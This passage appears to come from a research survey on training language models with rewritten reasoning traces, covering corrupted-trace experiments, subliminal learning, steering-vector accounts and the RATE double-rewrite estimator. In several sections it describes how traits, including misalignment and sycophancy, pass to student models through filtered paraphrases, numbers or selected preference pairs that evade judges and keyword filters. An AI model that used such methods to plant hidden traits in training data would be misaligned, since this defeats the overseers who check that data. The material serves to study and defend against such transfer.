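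| Change to the traces | Average accuracy (%) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3 | – |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 | −3.2 |
| 50% of digits randomised | 64.2 | −2.1 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 | −4.3 |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 | −63.6 |
| All keywords such as "wait" removed | 63.0 | −3.3 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 | −9.1 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | −10.2 |
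| All steps deleted, leaving the written solution | 49.5 | −16.8 |
| All steps replaced by steps from other traces | 44.5 | −21.8 |

The smaller differences may be noise. One of the four tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems but counts for a quarter of the average. The model trained on wrong answers solved three fewer of them, which accounts for 2.5 of the 3.2 points it lost. Removing a fifth of the keywords also lowered the average more than removing all of them did. Disordered steps lowered it much more, and the drop grew as more steps were out of place.

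Deleting steps also shortened the trained model's answers on AIME from about 13,000 tokens to 620, so length could explain some of that loss. But it can't explain the effect of shuffling, which lengthened the answers to about 18,000 tokens and still eliminated the whole gain from training. Over 92% of those answers opened with a phrase like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider, so the model had learned the phrases that go with backtracking but not how to backtrack.

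The preprint's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", goes too far, since randomising every digit destroyed the model's ability to do mathematics. A short calculation suggests why 70% was tolerable and 100% was not. If a fraction q of digits is replaced by random ones, the correct digit still appears in its place with probability

(1 − q) + q/10

For q = 0.7, the correct digit has a probability of 0.37 and each of the nine wrong digits 0.07. The correct digit is still by far the most likely, so a model that usually writes the most likely digit will usually be right. For q = 1, all ten digits are equally likely, so there is nothing to learn. The result therefore shows that the model tolerates random errors, but not that it tolerates errors that follow a pattern.

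### What remains mixed

Each study addresses a weakness in the other. Gandhi and colleagues followed the priming with reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers, which could have corrected whatever the wrong traces taught. Li and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, and wrong answers still did little harm. Their shuffling test breaks up the whole argument, so it can't show that backtracking in particular matters, but the priming experiment varied individual habits directly. Together, the studies make it likely that a model can learn useful habits from traces whose final answers are wrong, with or without reinforcement learning afterward.

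Neither study fully separates form from content. "34 − 3 = 31, which is too low" is a check, but it also adds information by identifying a dead end that is absent from the direct solution. Shuffling keeps every sentence but changes what the sentences establish, since "so x = 5" doesn't follow from anything if it comes before the equation. Replacing a step in a geometry proof with one about combinatorics changes the content outright, although Li and colleagues count this as a change of structure.

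A wrong answer is also a poor sign of wrong reasoning. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, read ten traces with wrong answers from Gemma-2-27B and found only minor flaws in six. Of ten traces with right answers, four were fundamentally flawed. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used a program to check the working and found the same mismatch on long problems. On problems that needed 23 operations, 31.6% of correct answers had invalid working.

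Traces with wrong answers therefore still contain a lot of correct mathematics, and Chandra and colleagues tested what happens without it. They had Gemma write solutions that were flawed throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. A small model, Gemma-2-2B, scored 23% on a mathematics test after training only on solutions that reached the right answer, 18% when flawed solutions replaced a quarter of them, and 8% when flawed solutions replaced them all. It scored 19% after training on ordinary traces with wrong answers. The working also has to concern the problem at hand. When Cai and colleagues paired well-formed traces with the wrong questions, reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing.

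### Repair by reinforcement learning

Chandra and colleagues found that three models solved 16% to 21% of Countdown games after training on wrong-answer traces, compared with 34% to 38% after training on correct traces. Gandhi and colleagues had found no difference in the same game. The most likely reason is that they went on to train their models with reinforcement learning, while Chandra and colleagues did not.

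Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested this directly with OLMo-2-1B and school arithmetic problems. They planted realistic mistakes, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and carried each one through to the end of the solution. Their 361 versions of the training set varied in the type and position of the mistake and the share of traces affected. A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right. After fine-tuning alone, accuracy was 43.6% with correct traces and averaged 13.8% when every trace was corrupted. These patterned mistakes did far more damage than most of the random digits had, although the model was also much smaller. After reinforcement learning, accuracy was about 60% whatever share of the traces had been corrupted.

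Another result from the same study limits how much these habits can explain. The researchers fine-tuned the model on just eight three-line traces, each of which gave a false sum such as 655 + 115 = 26 and contained no checking, backtracking or subgoals. After reinforcement learning, the model reached 69.3%, compared with 60.7% after fine-tuning on full, correct solutions and 35.0% with no fine-tuning. Eight true sums gave only 60.9%, so chance probably plays a large part in any one figure, but almost all the other short sets also beat every set of full solutions.

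The eight traces could teach the layout, including the mark that the grader required before the final answer. Some of the benefit of priming in other experiments may therefore come from layout too. Layout is unlikely to explain the whole benefit on Countdown, where Cai and colleagues found a large gap between traces with no backtracks and traces with one. School arithmetic can usually be solved without backtracking, whereas Countdown requires a search. The short sets also had at most 256 examples, compared with almost 7,000 full solutions, so the comparison partly reflects how much fine-tuning the model received.

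### Rewriting traces in another style

Rewording traces without adding habits can also make them better or worse to learn from. In what was in effect a placebo rewrite, Chandra and colleagues instructed Gemma-2-27B to paraphrase human solutions, keeping them correct and adding no details. Training on the paraphrases raised accuracy on the mathematics test from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. On a programming test, three models gained 5, 6 and 18 points. The researchers attribute the gains to wording closer to what the models would write themselves, although the measured change in familiarity was small.

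*The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) reports that answers polished by a stronger model scored higher on quality but could teach small models less than the small models' own answers did. An experiment that adds backtracking by rewriting traces therefore needs a placebo arm, in which the same model rewrites the traces without adding backtracking.

Some recent work tries to stop competitors from training on a company's outputs by making traces harder to learn from. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) alters the words and structure of a trace while trying to keep its information. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) added a vector to Gemma-3-12B's activations as it wrote, to make it think aloud, use heavy jargon, digress to an irrelevant problem, or follow a wrong path before correcting itself. Most of its answers remained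 correct. When four smaller models were trained on a mixture of these styles, their accuracy on two mathematics tests was about 6% to 12% lower than when they were trained on ordinary traces.

Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, then rewrote the traces in a plain, direct style, and training on the results restored the lost accuracy. The useful content had evidently survived the change of style. But Qwen was also instructed to cut anything irrelevant, so the recovery could come from removing digressions as well as from plainer wording. The digressing style adds content by design, and it lowered one model's accuracy on school arithmetic by up to 32%. The style that starts down a wrong path is a form of backtracking, and for most of the models it lowered accuracy on the harder test more than any other style did.

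## Does the rewriting model leave traces of its own?

Besides visible habits of phrasing, a rewriter can leave traces that no reader would notice. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from the model that wrote its training text, even though the text does not express that trait. Cloud and colleagues, who reported the effect in 2025, told a model to love owls in a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest, without the system prompt. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) states that this copy chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than a copy that had not been fine-tuned. Code and mathematical working also passed on preferences, and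 numbers written by a misaligned model made the copy misaligned.

In this research, the teacher is the model that writes the text and the student is the model that trains on it. A list of numbers has no meaning for the teacher to preserve, so it is a poor guide to rewriting experiments. Gisler and colleagues used faithful paraphrases, which are much closer to what a rewriting experiment produces.

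### Paraphrases from a model told to love dolphins

Both teacher and student were GPT-4.1 nano. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, for example about how microscopes magnify small objects. The teacher's system prompt told it to love a particular animal, but each request told it to paraphrase the sentence faithfully and keep its own views out. It produced 15 or 16 paraphrases of every sentence. A second teacher did the same job with no system prompt, so its output serves as a placebo rewrite.

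Gisler and colleagues then filtered the paraphrases heavily. They kept only those that GPT-4o-mini scored above 0.95 for fidelity on a scale from 0 to 1. A keyword filter removed words associated with the animal. For eagles, the list included "talon" and "nest" but also "keen", "powerful" and "vision". They had GPT-5-mini rescore thousands of the dolphin and eagle paraphrases to check GPT-4o-mini's scores. It rejected about 2% of those that GPT-4o-mini had accepted, and the rejected ones showed no consistent shift in meaning. Many were clumsy or began with a stray "Sure!".

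They fine-tuned one student on 10,000 paraphrases from each teacher and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each. The table shows how often each model named the animal in question.

| Animal | No fine-tuning | Neutral teacher | Teacher told to love the animal | Difference between teachers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% | 19.1 points (12.3 to 25.9) |
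| Eagle | 13.6% | 18.9% | 30.1% | 11.1 points (5.4 to 16.9) |
| Owl | 12.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% | 3.6 points (−1.1 to 8.2) |
| Elephant | 6.0% | 8.8% | 11.4% | 2.6 points (1.0 to 4.3) |
| Wolf | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 2.1 points (0.3 to 4.0) |

The effect was large for dolphins and eagles, small for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. In an earlier draft, with a different paraphrasing instruction, dogs and flies showed no effect. The intervals cover variation between questions but not between training runs, so the two smallest effects are less certain than they look. The neutral teacher was an important control because its paraphrases alone raised the preference for eagles by 5.3 points. Comparing the eagle student with the untrained model would have given an effect of 16.5 points instead of 11.1.

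In a harder test, the teachers paraphrased 1,000 sentences attacking their own favourite animal, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The first judge rejected about half of the dolphin paraphrases and 61% of the eagle ones. The second judge, now told to look for softened criticism, rejected 1% to 2% of the rest. Among these, the researchers found seven dolphin paraphrases and two eagle ones that weakened or reversed the attack. One turned a proposal to cut funding for dolphin conservation into a proposal to increase it.

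Students trained on these attacks still came to prefer the animal. The difference between teachers was 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles, about the same as with the unrelated sentences. Neutral paraphrases of the attacks left the preference roughly unchanged, so frequent mentions of dolphins do not explain the result. But this also means that training on paraphrased insults does little to make a model dislike dolphins. Gisler and colleagues acknowledge that hostile content might block the effect in a task that depended more on the model's preferences, such as stating an opinion.

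They also acknowledge that no humans checked the paraphrases for fidelity and that subtle differences in meaning may remain. One may be that a model told to love something writes a little more cheerfully. In their word counts, the teacher told to love eagles used "adventures" 12 times, "harmony" 10 times and "enjoy" 9 times, while the neutral teacher never used any of them. The dolphin teacher used "enjoy" 8 times and the neutral one once. This is weak evidence, though, because the training set had about ten paraphrases of each sentence, so a single source sentence could account for most uses of a word. Some words will also differ by chance when thousands are compared.

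Gisler and colleagues trained the student on the same request that the teacher had received, including the original sentence. Most rewriting studies don't do this. In the warmth study, for example, the rewriter received a reply to restyle, but the student received only the user's message. Earlier work with numbers found weaker transmission when the student's request was worded differently from the teacher's, so hidden traces may be weaker in an ordinary rewriting experiment.

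### One direction in the model's activity

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of how text about nothing in particular can carry a preference. A steering vector is a list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activity, pushes its behaviour in a certain direction. They computed one for the teacher and one for the student:

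v_teacher = Eₓ[h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

v_student = Eₓ[h′(neutral prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

Here x is a request, h is the original model's internal activity, h′ is the student's, and Eₓ is the average over requests. The first vector measures what the system prompt does to the teacher, and the second measures what training does to the student. The student's vector aligned more closely with the teacher's as training on the teacher's numbers continued. A student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher showed little alignment.

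They then intervened on the vectors directly. Removing the teacher's vector while it wrote the numbers eliminated almost all of the transmission, even though the system prompt was still there. Adding the vector to a model with no such prompt produced numbers that transmitted the preference. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed more than half of the new behaviour. The account is therefore incomplete, as Blank and colleagues say, but well supported. It also held for paraphrases. When Llama 3.1 8B, told to love tigers, paraphrased a set of ordinary instructions and answers, a single vector again accounted for most of the effect on the student.

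The explanation may also account for why the results differ between animals. Across 16 animals, Blank and colleagues could largely predict whether a preference would transfer by measuring how strongly the teacher's vector changed the original model's answers. The owl vector may be weaker than the dolphin vector in GPT-4.1 nano, but outside researchers can't check because OpenAI has not released the model's parameters.

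The most important result for rewriting experiments is that telling a model to adopt a manner of speaking can leave traces in its text even when the text shows no particular style. Blank and colleagues told a teacher model to be a pirate and had it write only numbers. A student trained on those numbers introduced itself as Captain Jack. Another student, trained on numbers from a teacher told to love haiku, answered questions about rivers and gardens in short verses.

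The student may also acquire a related trait instead of the intended one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training on a teacher's output changed the probability of 30 possible answers, such as 30 colours. In 678 of 900 cases, the answer in the teacher's prompt gained less, relative to its starting probability, than some other answer. For instance, training on the output of a teacher told to prefer emerald raised "green" more than "emerald". If styles behave like colours, a rewriter told to be warm might pass on a related trait such as agreeableness, and an experimenter would mistake that for an effect of the warm wording.

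It is less clear what in the text carries the signal. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping the frequency of each number the same but destroying any pattern in their order. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In some models, slight changes in how often the teacher uses each number can therefore be enough to carry the signal. The equivalent in a paraphrase would be changes in the frequency of many ordinary words, each too small to notice.

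### Does it require low-rank fine-tuning?

Researchers dispute how general the effect is, and the dispute centres on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added parameters. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the rank, which limits how many independent directions the update to each parameter matrix can have. In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Transfer of each preference weakened at higher and lower ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models. They concluded that the effect also needs an adaptive optimizer, which sets a separate step size for each parameter during training.

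Later experiments contradict both requirements. Tang and colleagues transferred preferences in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning and a plain, non-adaptive optimizer. Feng, Springer and colleagues explained much of the disagreement in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (November 2026). Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher told to love cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But with 500,000 different lists, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired a strong preference for cats.

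Hidden transfer does not depend on low-rank training, but low-rank training makes it appear with far less data. This is a problem for rewriting experiments, which often fine-tune small adapters on a few thousand texts. Full fine-tuning would probably reduce hidden transfer at that scale. Feng and colleagues also found that repeating a small dataset many times transmits less than adding new examples does.

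Whether a test detects the transferred trait can depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues used Qwen's default system prompt when training students on numbers from a teacher told to love wolves. At rank 32, the students named the wolf 50% of the time with that prompt and 13% with none, compared with 9% for the original model. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls through ten generations of models, each trained only on numbers from the one before. The tenth generation still mentioned owls in 21% of its answers with the default system prompt. Without it, the model never mentioned them, although its internal activity remained shifted in the same direction on every question. An experimenter looking for hidden traces should therefore test the student with the system prompt used in training, because a trait that doesn't show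 under a different prompt may still be present.

### Transfer between different base models

Cloud and colleagues found that numbers transmitted a trait only if the teacher and student shared a base model or behaved very similarly. The vector account may explain this. A steering vector has effects that make sense in any model, such as more mentions of owls, and side effects peculiar to one model, such as a preference for certain numbers. Filtering removes the general effects but leaves the side effects, and the same numbers have no particular connection with owls in a different model.

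Tang and colleagues tested this in thousands of training runs with small models. In the table, a run counts as a success if the student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting values, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
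| Different starting values and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between Pythia and OLMo is real, since 774 runs succeeded and chance would rarely produce more than 229. But it is weak, and the typical effect is even smaller than the medians, which leave out all the unsuccessful runs. A few pairs showed large increases, up to 19 points between Pythia and OLMo and 61 between Pythia models with different starting values and data order. Choosing a different model as the rewriter therefore greatly reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

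Traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher model told to admire something, such as the United Kingdom, answers everyday questions, and a judge removes any answer that hints at the admiration. The remaining answers can still influence student models from other families. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work traced this effect to faint cues in the meaning of the answers, which people and language-model judges can often identify by reading the data. The effect is therefore closer to content drift than to a hidden signal, and better checks could in principle catch it.

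Selecting text can have a similar effect even if nobody rewrites it. In logit-linear selection, researchers take existing pairs of better and worse answers and keep those in which a given system prompt would most increase a model's preference for the better one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that pairs chosen this way made several different student models more sycophantic or more misaligned. Filtering rewrites could therefore add a pattern to the data, for example when a judge picks the warmest of several candidates, and using a student from another model family would not prevent it.

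### Choosing the rewriter

Prompting a model to write warmly also changes its internal state, which may affect word choices that have nothing to do with warmth. Checking each rewrite against its source would not reveal this. The paraphrases about dolphins passed two judges and a keyword filter, and the corpus could still carry the trait even if every sentence were faithful.

A placebo rewrite controls for the rewriter's usual habits, but not for any marks left by the instruction to be warm, because the placebo rewriter never receives that instruction. Gisler and colleagues used this kind of control and still found a 19-point effect for dolphins. An opposite-direction rewrite doesn't solve the problem either, since an instruction to be cold may leave marks of its own.

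The best protection is a rewriter that does not share a base model with the student. Product names don't reliably show this, because developers often build one model by fine-tuning another. For example, one student in the replication by Shi and colleagues was a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3, so a Qwen3 rewriter would have been related to it. Word-swap rules avoid the problem altogether if the trait is simple enough, as do human editors if the corpus is small enough.

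Using several rewriters makes it possible to measure the effect of kinship as well as reduce it. Suppose models A and B each rewrite the corpus, and the experimenter trains copies of both models on each version. Let Δ_AB be the effect on student B of text rewritten by A, compared with a placebo from the same rewriter, and so on for the other combinations. The average extra effect of training on a model's own rewrites is

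κ = ½[(Δ_AA − Δ_BA) + (Δ_BB − Δ_AB)]

If A writes warmer text than B, that difference cancels out of κ because it enters once with each sign. Suppose errors increase by 9 points for Δ_AA, 6 for Δ_BA, 8 for Δ_BB and 7 for Δ_AB. Then κ is 2 points, and the effects between different models, 6 and 7 points, are the better estimate of the effect of warm wording. A nonzero κ would not prove that subliminal learning had occurred, because a model may also learn more readily from text that resembles its own. Mixing text from several rewriters in a single arm costs less to run and dilutes each model's traces, but it can't show how large those traces were.

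A more direct test would adapt the design with the dolphins. The experimenter gives the rewriter its warm system prompt but asks for faithful paraphrases in the original tone, then removes any that sound warmer than their sources. If a student trained on the remaining paraphrases makes more errors than one trained on placebo rewrites, visible warmth cannot be the reason.

Another way to look for traces could be to search for the system prompt that best explains a corpus. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a program that does this for preference data. The program recovered the hidden traits from selected pairs and returned almost only generic prompts for random ones. On openly warm rewrites it would presumably find only an instruction to be warm, so it would be more useful on the paraphrases that keep the original tone.

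### What this means for the warmth study

GPT-4o wrote all the warm replies in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues and was also one of the five students, so the conditions for subliminal learning in that student were close to ideal. The dispute over low-rank training gives little reason to dismiss this concern, because Cloud and colleagues had already found subliminal learning reliably in GPT-4o through the same OpenAI fine-tuning service. Ibrahim and colleagues describe that service as full fine-tuning, though Nief and colleagues point out that OpenAI does not publish the details.

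The other four students came from different model families and also became less accurate. GPT-4o's error rate rose by less than their average, both on the question alone (4.1 points against 7.5) and with a false belief added. If hidden marks specific to GPT-4o were the main cause, it should have lost the most accuracy. These results are good evidence that subliminal learning between copies of one model does not explain the overall result. They don't rule out a contribution in GPT-4o itself, because that model started out more accurate and was trained with different settings.

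The instructions may also have limited the risk. They described GPT-4o as an expert at turning replies into warm messages, whereas Gisler and colleagues told their teacher model that it loved dolphins. Describing an editing job may change the model's state less than giving it a persona, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

Cues that transfer between model families, such as slightly softer disagreement throughout the warm replies, could still explain the loss of accuracy in all five students. Having a second model, such as a Llama, rewrite the same replies would show whether the loss depends on which model does the rewriting, and would take little effort compared with the original study.

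## How can an experiment correct for imperfect rewrites?

No rewriter changes only the target trait, but an experimenter can choose a comparison in which many of the rewriter's faults cancel out. Reber and colleagues published the most fully developed method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), in 2025. RATE measures what an already trained reward model responds to and involves no training on the rewritten text, so applying it to training experiments requires extra assumptions.

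### Three ways to estimate what a grader rewards

A reward model gives each response to a prompt a score, R. Developers use these scores to train chatbots and to pick the best of several responses. If a reward model gives cheerful responses higher scores regardless of their quality, a chatbot trained with it will probably become more cheerful.

To measure such a preference, let y be a response without the trait. Let y⁺ be the same response rewritten to have the trait, and y⁺⁻ the result of rewriting y⁺ to remove it again. There are three possible estimates:

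- Naive: the average R of responses that have the trait, minus the average R of different responses that lack it.
- One rewrite: the average of R(y⁺) − R(y).
- Two rewrites (RATE): the average of R(y⁺) − R(y⁺⁻).

For responses that have the trait from the start, the rewriter removes it first and then restores it. RATE averages over both groups.

The naive estimate includes the effect of anything that tends to accompany the trait. The one-rewrite estimate avoids this but compares rewritten text with original text. In one of the researchers' examples, the trait is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. A review beginning "It wsa great to see" scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see" but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. With one rewrite, starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o restored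 the "It was", the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6, so the two-rewrite estimate is zero.

Changes in content can cancel in the same way. To make another review start with a vowel, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend". The second rewrite produced "My ex-girlfriend", so both versions that RATE compares mention an ex-girlfriend.

### Two assumptions and a short proof

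Reber and colleagues describe a response by three things: the trait w (1 if present, 0 if absent); the features z that the rewriter never changes, such as topic; and the features ξ that it might change, such as typos and formatting. They make two assumptions.

1. Off-target changes do not depend on direction. Whether the rewriter is adding the trait or removing it, the new ξ comes from the same probability distribution.
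2. The effects add. The reward is a sum, R = f(w, z) + g(ξ), so a corrected typo is worth the same in a response with the trait as in one without it. Both f and g may also depend on the prompt.

The proof needs little more than subtraction. Suppose the first rewrite produces the features ξ₁ and the second produces ξ₂. The expected difference between the two rewritten versions is

E[R(y⁺) − R(y⁺⁻)] = f(1, z) − f(0, z) + E[g(ξ₁)] − E[g(ξ₂)]

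The last two terms cancel because ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution, leaving f(1, z) − f(0, z), the effect of changing the trait alone. With only one rewrite, the last two terms are E[g(ξ₁)] − g(ξ₀), where ξ₀ describes the original text, and they need not cancel. If the responses are sampled at random and the reward is bounded, the two-rewrite estimate is correct on average and its random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses.

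The first assumption allows the rewriter's changes to vary, as long as they occur equally often in both directions, but it rules out changes that build up with each rewrite. If an extra rewrite raises the score by d, RATE's estimate is d too low for responses that started without the trait and d too high for those that started with it. These errors cancel only if the sample has equal numbers of both kinds of response. In the study by Belem and colleagues, the paraphrased scientific findings roughly fit the assumption, but the radiology reports, which kept drifting, did not.

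### When the typos go in only one direction

Suppose the trait adds 4 points to a response's score and correcting its typos adds 3. A response with typos and without the trait scores 0. If the rewriter corrects typos whenever it rewrites, the first rewrite, which adds the trait, scores 7, and the second, which removes it again, scores 3. Comparing the first rewrite with the original response gives an estimate of 7 for the trait's effect, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct value, 7 − 3 = 4.

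The table shows what happens if the rewriter corrects typos in only one direction.

| When the rewriter corrects typos | Original | Trait added | Trait removed again | One-rewrite estimate | Two-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Only when adding the trait | 0 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Only when removing the trait | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

In the last row, RATE is biased again. It underestimates the effect by 3 points because the version with the trait still has its typos and the version without it does not, while the single rewrite happens to be right. The middle row also breaks the first assumption, but this doesn't bias the estimate because the second rewrite doesn't put the typos back. For responses that start with the trait, the order of the rewrites is reversed, and a rewriter that corrects typos only when adding the trait would produce an estimate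 of 7.

### The round-trip test

Rewriting a text twice, first to change the trait and then to change it back, can also check the rewriter. If it changed only the trait, the second rewrite would restore the original scores. Reber and colleagues tried this by changing sentiment in HH-RLHF, a set of chatbot conversations, and scoring the texts with a reward model called ArmoRM. The scores did not return to their original distribution, so the rewriter had made other changes that lasted.

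However, RATE can still be accurate when a rewriter fails this test. The rewriter that always corrects typos fails because the score ends at 3 instead of 0, yet the two-rewrite estimate is exact.

Passing the test is not much reassurance either, because the test misses side effects that reverse along with the trait. Suppose warmth raises the score by 4 points, but the rewriter also softens claims when it adds warmth, which lowers the score by 3, and makes them firm again when it removes the warmth. The original, the warm version and the version with the warmth removed then score 0, 1 and 0. The round trip looks perfect, yet both estimates put the effect of warmth at 1 point instead of 4. To detect this, researchers have to compare the claims in the warm version with those in the original.

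### How well did RATE work?

Testing an estimator requires cases where the true effect is known. Reber and colleagues therefore added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel, and varied the share of misspelled words. As that share rose, the naive and one-rewrite estimates showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while RATE's estimate stayed near the true effect of zero. The typos had to be in only one group, because if both had equally many, the one-rewrite errors would have had opposite signs and cancelled in the average.

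In a second test, a sentiment classifier served as the reward model and the trait was length, which should barely affect whether a review counts as positive. Across samples of about 9,000 reviews, the researchers raised the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100% and lowered the share of negative reviews that were long from 50% to 0%. The naive estimate changed greatly. The one-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downwards, and RATE's estimate did not change.

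Both tests had a true effect of about zero, so they show that RATE does not find an effect where there is none, but not that it measures the size of a real effect accurately. A third experiment comes closer to testing that. It measured how helpfulness affects ArmoRM's scores on 5,148 responses as the researchers increased the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. RATE's estimate was positive, as expected, and stayed nearly constant as the correlation rose, but nobody knows the true value.

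On working reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of reward models' supposed preference for long answers may come from naive measurement. They also tested a model from the company NCSOFT that was meant to correct such preferences in an earlier model. RATE's estimate of its improvement on length was smaller than the naive method's estimate, and RATE also indicated that the model might have started to penalise complexity.

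The method is also cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. But it can't help if the trait makes no sense for the text. For example, when GPT-4o was told to vary the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square".

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's double rewrites to study five habits of chatbots: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery. For each habit, it compared reward models' preferences with the majority verdict of three people on 100 pairs of responses. The models disagreed with the majority 39.4% of the time on average, and over half the time for jargon and vagueness.

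To correct this, the researchers fine-tuned the reward models on new pairs. Each pair ranked a response that people had preferred above a rejected response that GPT-4o had rewritten to show the habit. Disagreement fell to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The researchers attribute these increases to overcorrection.

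Bharadwaj and colleagues used two rewrites to measure the habits but only one to make the training pairs. In every new pair, GPT-4o had rewritten the losing response but not the winning one. A reward model could have learned to penalize GPT-4o's rewrites as well as jargon. Having GPT-4o rewrite the winning responses too, without adding the habit, would have removed that difference.

### Carrying the idea over to training

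Extending RATE to training experiments would require three arms. The first trains on the original replies, the second on warm rewrites, and the third on those rewrites after the same rewriter has restored the original tone. The difference between the second and third arms corresponds to RATE's estimate, and the difference between the third and first is a round-trip test on trained models. The theorem does not cover this extension.

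One reason is that the theorem is about an average of separate scores, so 10,000 graded responses give 10,000 observations. In a training experiment, each trained model is one observation, so the n in 1/√n is the number of training runs in each arm.

The other reason is that additivity is doubtful. Wang and colleagues found that models became misaligned only after bad answers passed a certain share of the training data, which would not happen if each answer contributed a fixed amount.

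Without additivity, the comparison can still be informative, but it answers a different question. In the opening section's notation, b(trait, off-target changes, imprint), if the last two are the same in both rewritten arms, the difference between the arms is

b(1,1,1) − b(0,1,1)

This is the trait's effect in rewritten text, whereas τ is its effect in the original text. In the invented example from that section, the error rate was 19% after training on longer answers and 26% after training on answers that were both warmer and longer. If the returned replies stay long, the two-rewrite comparison gives 26 − 19 = 7 points. That is the correct effect of warmth in long answers, but the effect in answers of the original length is 3 points. The one-rewrite comparison gives 6 points, which is slightly closer to 3.

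Repeated rewriting is also a bigger problem here. Most training corpora start almost entirely without the trait, so the returned text has always been rewritten once more than the warm text, and nothing balances the extra damage. The experimenter can equalise the number of rewrites by having the rewriter paraphrase the originals neutrally before making them warm. However, the last instruction still differs between the arms, and an instruction can leave hidden traces in the text.

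The cold arm of the warmth study may also have used rewrites of rewrites, but the second instruction was to make the text cold rather than restore its original style.

### What other controls remove

Other corrections make different assumptions, and an experiment can combine several of them.

| Correction | Error it removes | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite of a rewrite | Lasting changes that both versions share | Changes that reverse with the trait; damage that grows with each rewrite |
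| Placebo rewrite | The rewriter's usual habits | Changes caused only by the instruction to add the trait |
| Opposite-direction rewrite | Changes that occur in both directions | Side effects that reverse with the trait; unequal effects of the two directions |
| Length matching | Differences in length | All other differences, plus any content cut or added to match the length |
| Regression adjustment | Effects of measured features, if the model of them is right | Effects of unmeasured features and of those that always accompany the trait |
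| Graded doses | Effects that are the same at every dose | Side effects that grow with the trait |

**Placebo rewrites.** A placebo text is rewritten once, like the text with the trait, so both arms go through the same number of rewrites. Placebos are especially important when rewriting alone changes the trained model. Wang and colleagues, for example, found that barely noticeable rewrites made models less misaligned. A placebo may still be a poor match, because a rewriter told to leave the tone alone may hardly change the text, while one told to add warmth rewrites every sentence. The experimenter should therefore ask for a thorough rewording in the placebo arm and check that both arms differ from the originals by similar amounts.

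A control that has no effect on one model may affect another. Domingues and colleagues measured the increase in harmful behaviour in their harmless controls on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase. Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code reached 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. An experimenter who had used a control result from another model would have attributed that whole change to the harmful data.

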